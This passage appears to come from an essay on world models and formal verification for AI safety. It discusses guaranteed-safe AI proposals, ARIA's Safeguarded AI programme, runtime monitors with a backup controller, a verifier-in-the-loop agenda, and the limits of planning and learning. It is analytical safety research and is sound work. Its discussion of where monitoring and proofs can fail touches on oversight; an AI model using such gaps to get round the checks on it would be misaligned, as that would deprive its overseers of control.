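They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, so is a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument resembles Richens and colleagues' theorem and has the same limitation, which is that the dangerous system's model might be spread through a network in a form that no verifier can use. Guaranteeing safety is also harder than carrying out an attack, because a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

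Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most persuasive of the three, because an engineer or a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But it is a reason to write world models down, not a reason to expect them to be accurate enough for a proof. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the proposal to the models structural engineers use to design bridges. Engineers trust these models a great deal, but they also add safety margins and test materials, because the steel can be faulty even when the calculation is correct.

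The proposal has a similar safeguard, in which software would monitor the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller would take over if it found any. This makes the scheme more practical, but part of its safety then depends on noticing errors in time rather than on the proof.

Work on these ideas has moved towards fields with better models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected leading AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without its help. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is instead expanding its tools for modelling and verification, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and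 microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because people design software and chips to follow exact rules. Success there would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital ward well enough to prove things about it.

### World models that a verifier helps to write

If people can't write adequate models for every situation, AI systems might write their own and have a verifier check them. Delgrange proposes a loop for an agent that meets something new, such as a blocked corridor in the warehouse:

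1. A language model proposes a formal specification of the task, based on its instructions and what the agent has seen.
2. It writes a program that describes how the new environment behaves.
3. A verifier tests the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program or divides the task into smaller ones.
5. The agent acts, collects new observations and starts again.

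The third and fifth steps catch different mistakes. The verifier can find a route left open by the program on which the robot could hit a worker, but it can't detect that the program wrongly describes the corridor as clear. The agent discovers that error when it gets there. The loop therefore needs both logical checks and new experience.

Delgrange also wants the agent to keep track of where its model is reliable. One existing method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model that fits the data and changes the agent's behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. The shortcut through the warehouse would fail this test, because a model with forklifts on the shortcut fits the data just as well as one without. This makes the agent cautious, and if it refuses every route it knows little about, it may never learn that a good one is safe.

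This is a research agenda, not a working system. Some of the parts exist, including methods for measuring how far a learned model differs from its environment, but many of them make conservative estimates or don't work in large environments. Delgrange expects difficulties with inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as the loop repeats. Djaffal and colleagues' results suggest another difficulty, because the language models they tested very often wrote programs that passed the mechanical checks but described the wrong game.

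### Whether the two together would be enough

A system could have an accurate world model and a checker that never made a mistake, and still choose poor actions. Chess comes close to this case. The rules describe exactly how each move changes the board, and a short program can recognise checkmate. With unlimited time, a computer would need nothing more, because it could check every line of play. In practice, a program with only the rules and a test for checkmate would play very badly. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related observation that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays it well.

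Most problems outside games are far harder to search. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks readers to imagine planning a holiday by working out in advance the 800 million muscle activations it will take. Even if each activation were either on or off, the number of possible sequences would have about 240 million digits. A perfect model could predict the result of any sequence, and a perfect checker could confirm whether it led to a good holiday, but a system with both would never find a good sequence by trying them.

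Russell says people manage through hierarchy, which is much the same ability that Hafner calls temporal abstraction. A better world model could provide part of this ability by predicting the results of large actions, such as "fly to Rome", without going through the small ones.

Neither a checker nor a world model includes knowledge of which plans are worth considering. In Blocks World, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This is a good strategy, but a complete description of how blocks move wouldn't include it. A system can work out strategies by practising inside a world model, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft, but this takes a learning method and a lot of computation, and the result is a policy, which is separate from the world model. So a general system needs a way to propose good plans as well as a model and a checker. Language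 models have become strong at proposing plans, which may be why joining them to checkers has worked so well.

A system also has to decide what to observe. Suppose a robot has time to try only one door. The front door is unlocked 80% of the time, and the side door works 70% of the time. Without looking, the robot should choose the front door. If it can first look at the front lock, it can use the side door when the front is locked, and its chance of getting through rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. A planner can work this out by treating "look at the lock" as an action that changes what the robot knows. With a good enough world model, one that covers the robot's own uncertainty as well as the doors, a planner can therefore make most decisions about what to observe, but not all of them. If the model has no variable for locks, the planner can't consider looking at one, and the robot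 will need some other way to notice that its predictions keep failing.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was easy to train for. Patel thinks the reply missed the point that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, or for each new small task. AI companies were putting effort into teaching models particular skills in advance, such as browsing the web or using Excel, and Patel saw this as a sign that the models couldn't learn them on the job.

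A commenter on the essay suggests that models might manage without changing their weights, by taking notes and keeping them in view. The results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made this more plausible, but those games are short and a job can last for years. The commenter also suggests that thousands of copies of a model could pool their experience, but notes that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which a system can't practise a thousand times.

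In principle, a world model can handle learning too. It could cover many possible worlds, with a probability for each, and update those probabilities after every observation. Learning how a particular laboratory stains its slides would then mean working out which kind of laboratory it is. Zhu similarly argues that in an unknown environment, a record of past events is useful even to an agent that can see the whole current state, because it helps to reveal how the environment works. But exact calculation over so many possible worlds is far too slow, and it requires the true world to be among them. A real system needs an approximate way to update its model, and sometimes to add possibilities it had never considered. A checker doesn't provide this, because it can show that a prediction was wrong but not what to believe instead.

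Goals are the clearest omission. Zhu's framework assumes that someone has supplied the task and a way to score the results, and none of the four ingredients on Marcus's 2020 list supplies goals. This matters less for general AI than it might seem, because a system can be good at a task without having chosen it. People can set the main goals, and a good planner can work out the subgoals.

They will often state those goals badly, and a better world model would help a great deal. If it covered people as well as objects, it could predict that someone who asks for a quiet hotel would not want one that has closed. Dalrymple and colleagues consider defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, which turns part of an ethical question into a prediction. But something outside the model still has to decide whose judgement counts. It also has to make the system act on that judgement,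 since a con artist could use the same model of people to work out what a victim wants to hear.
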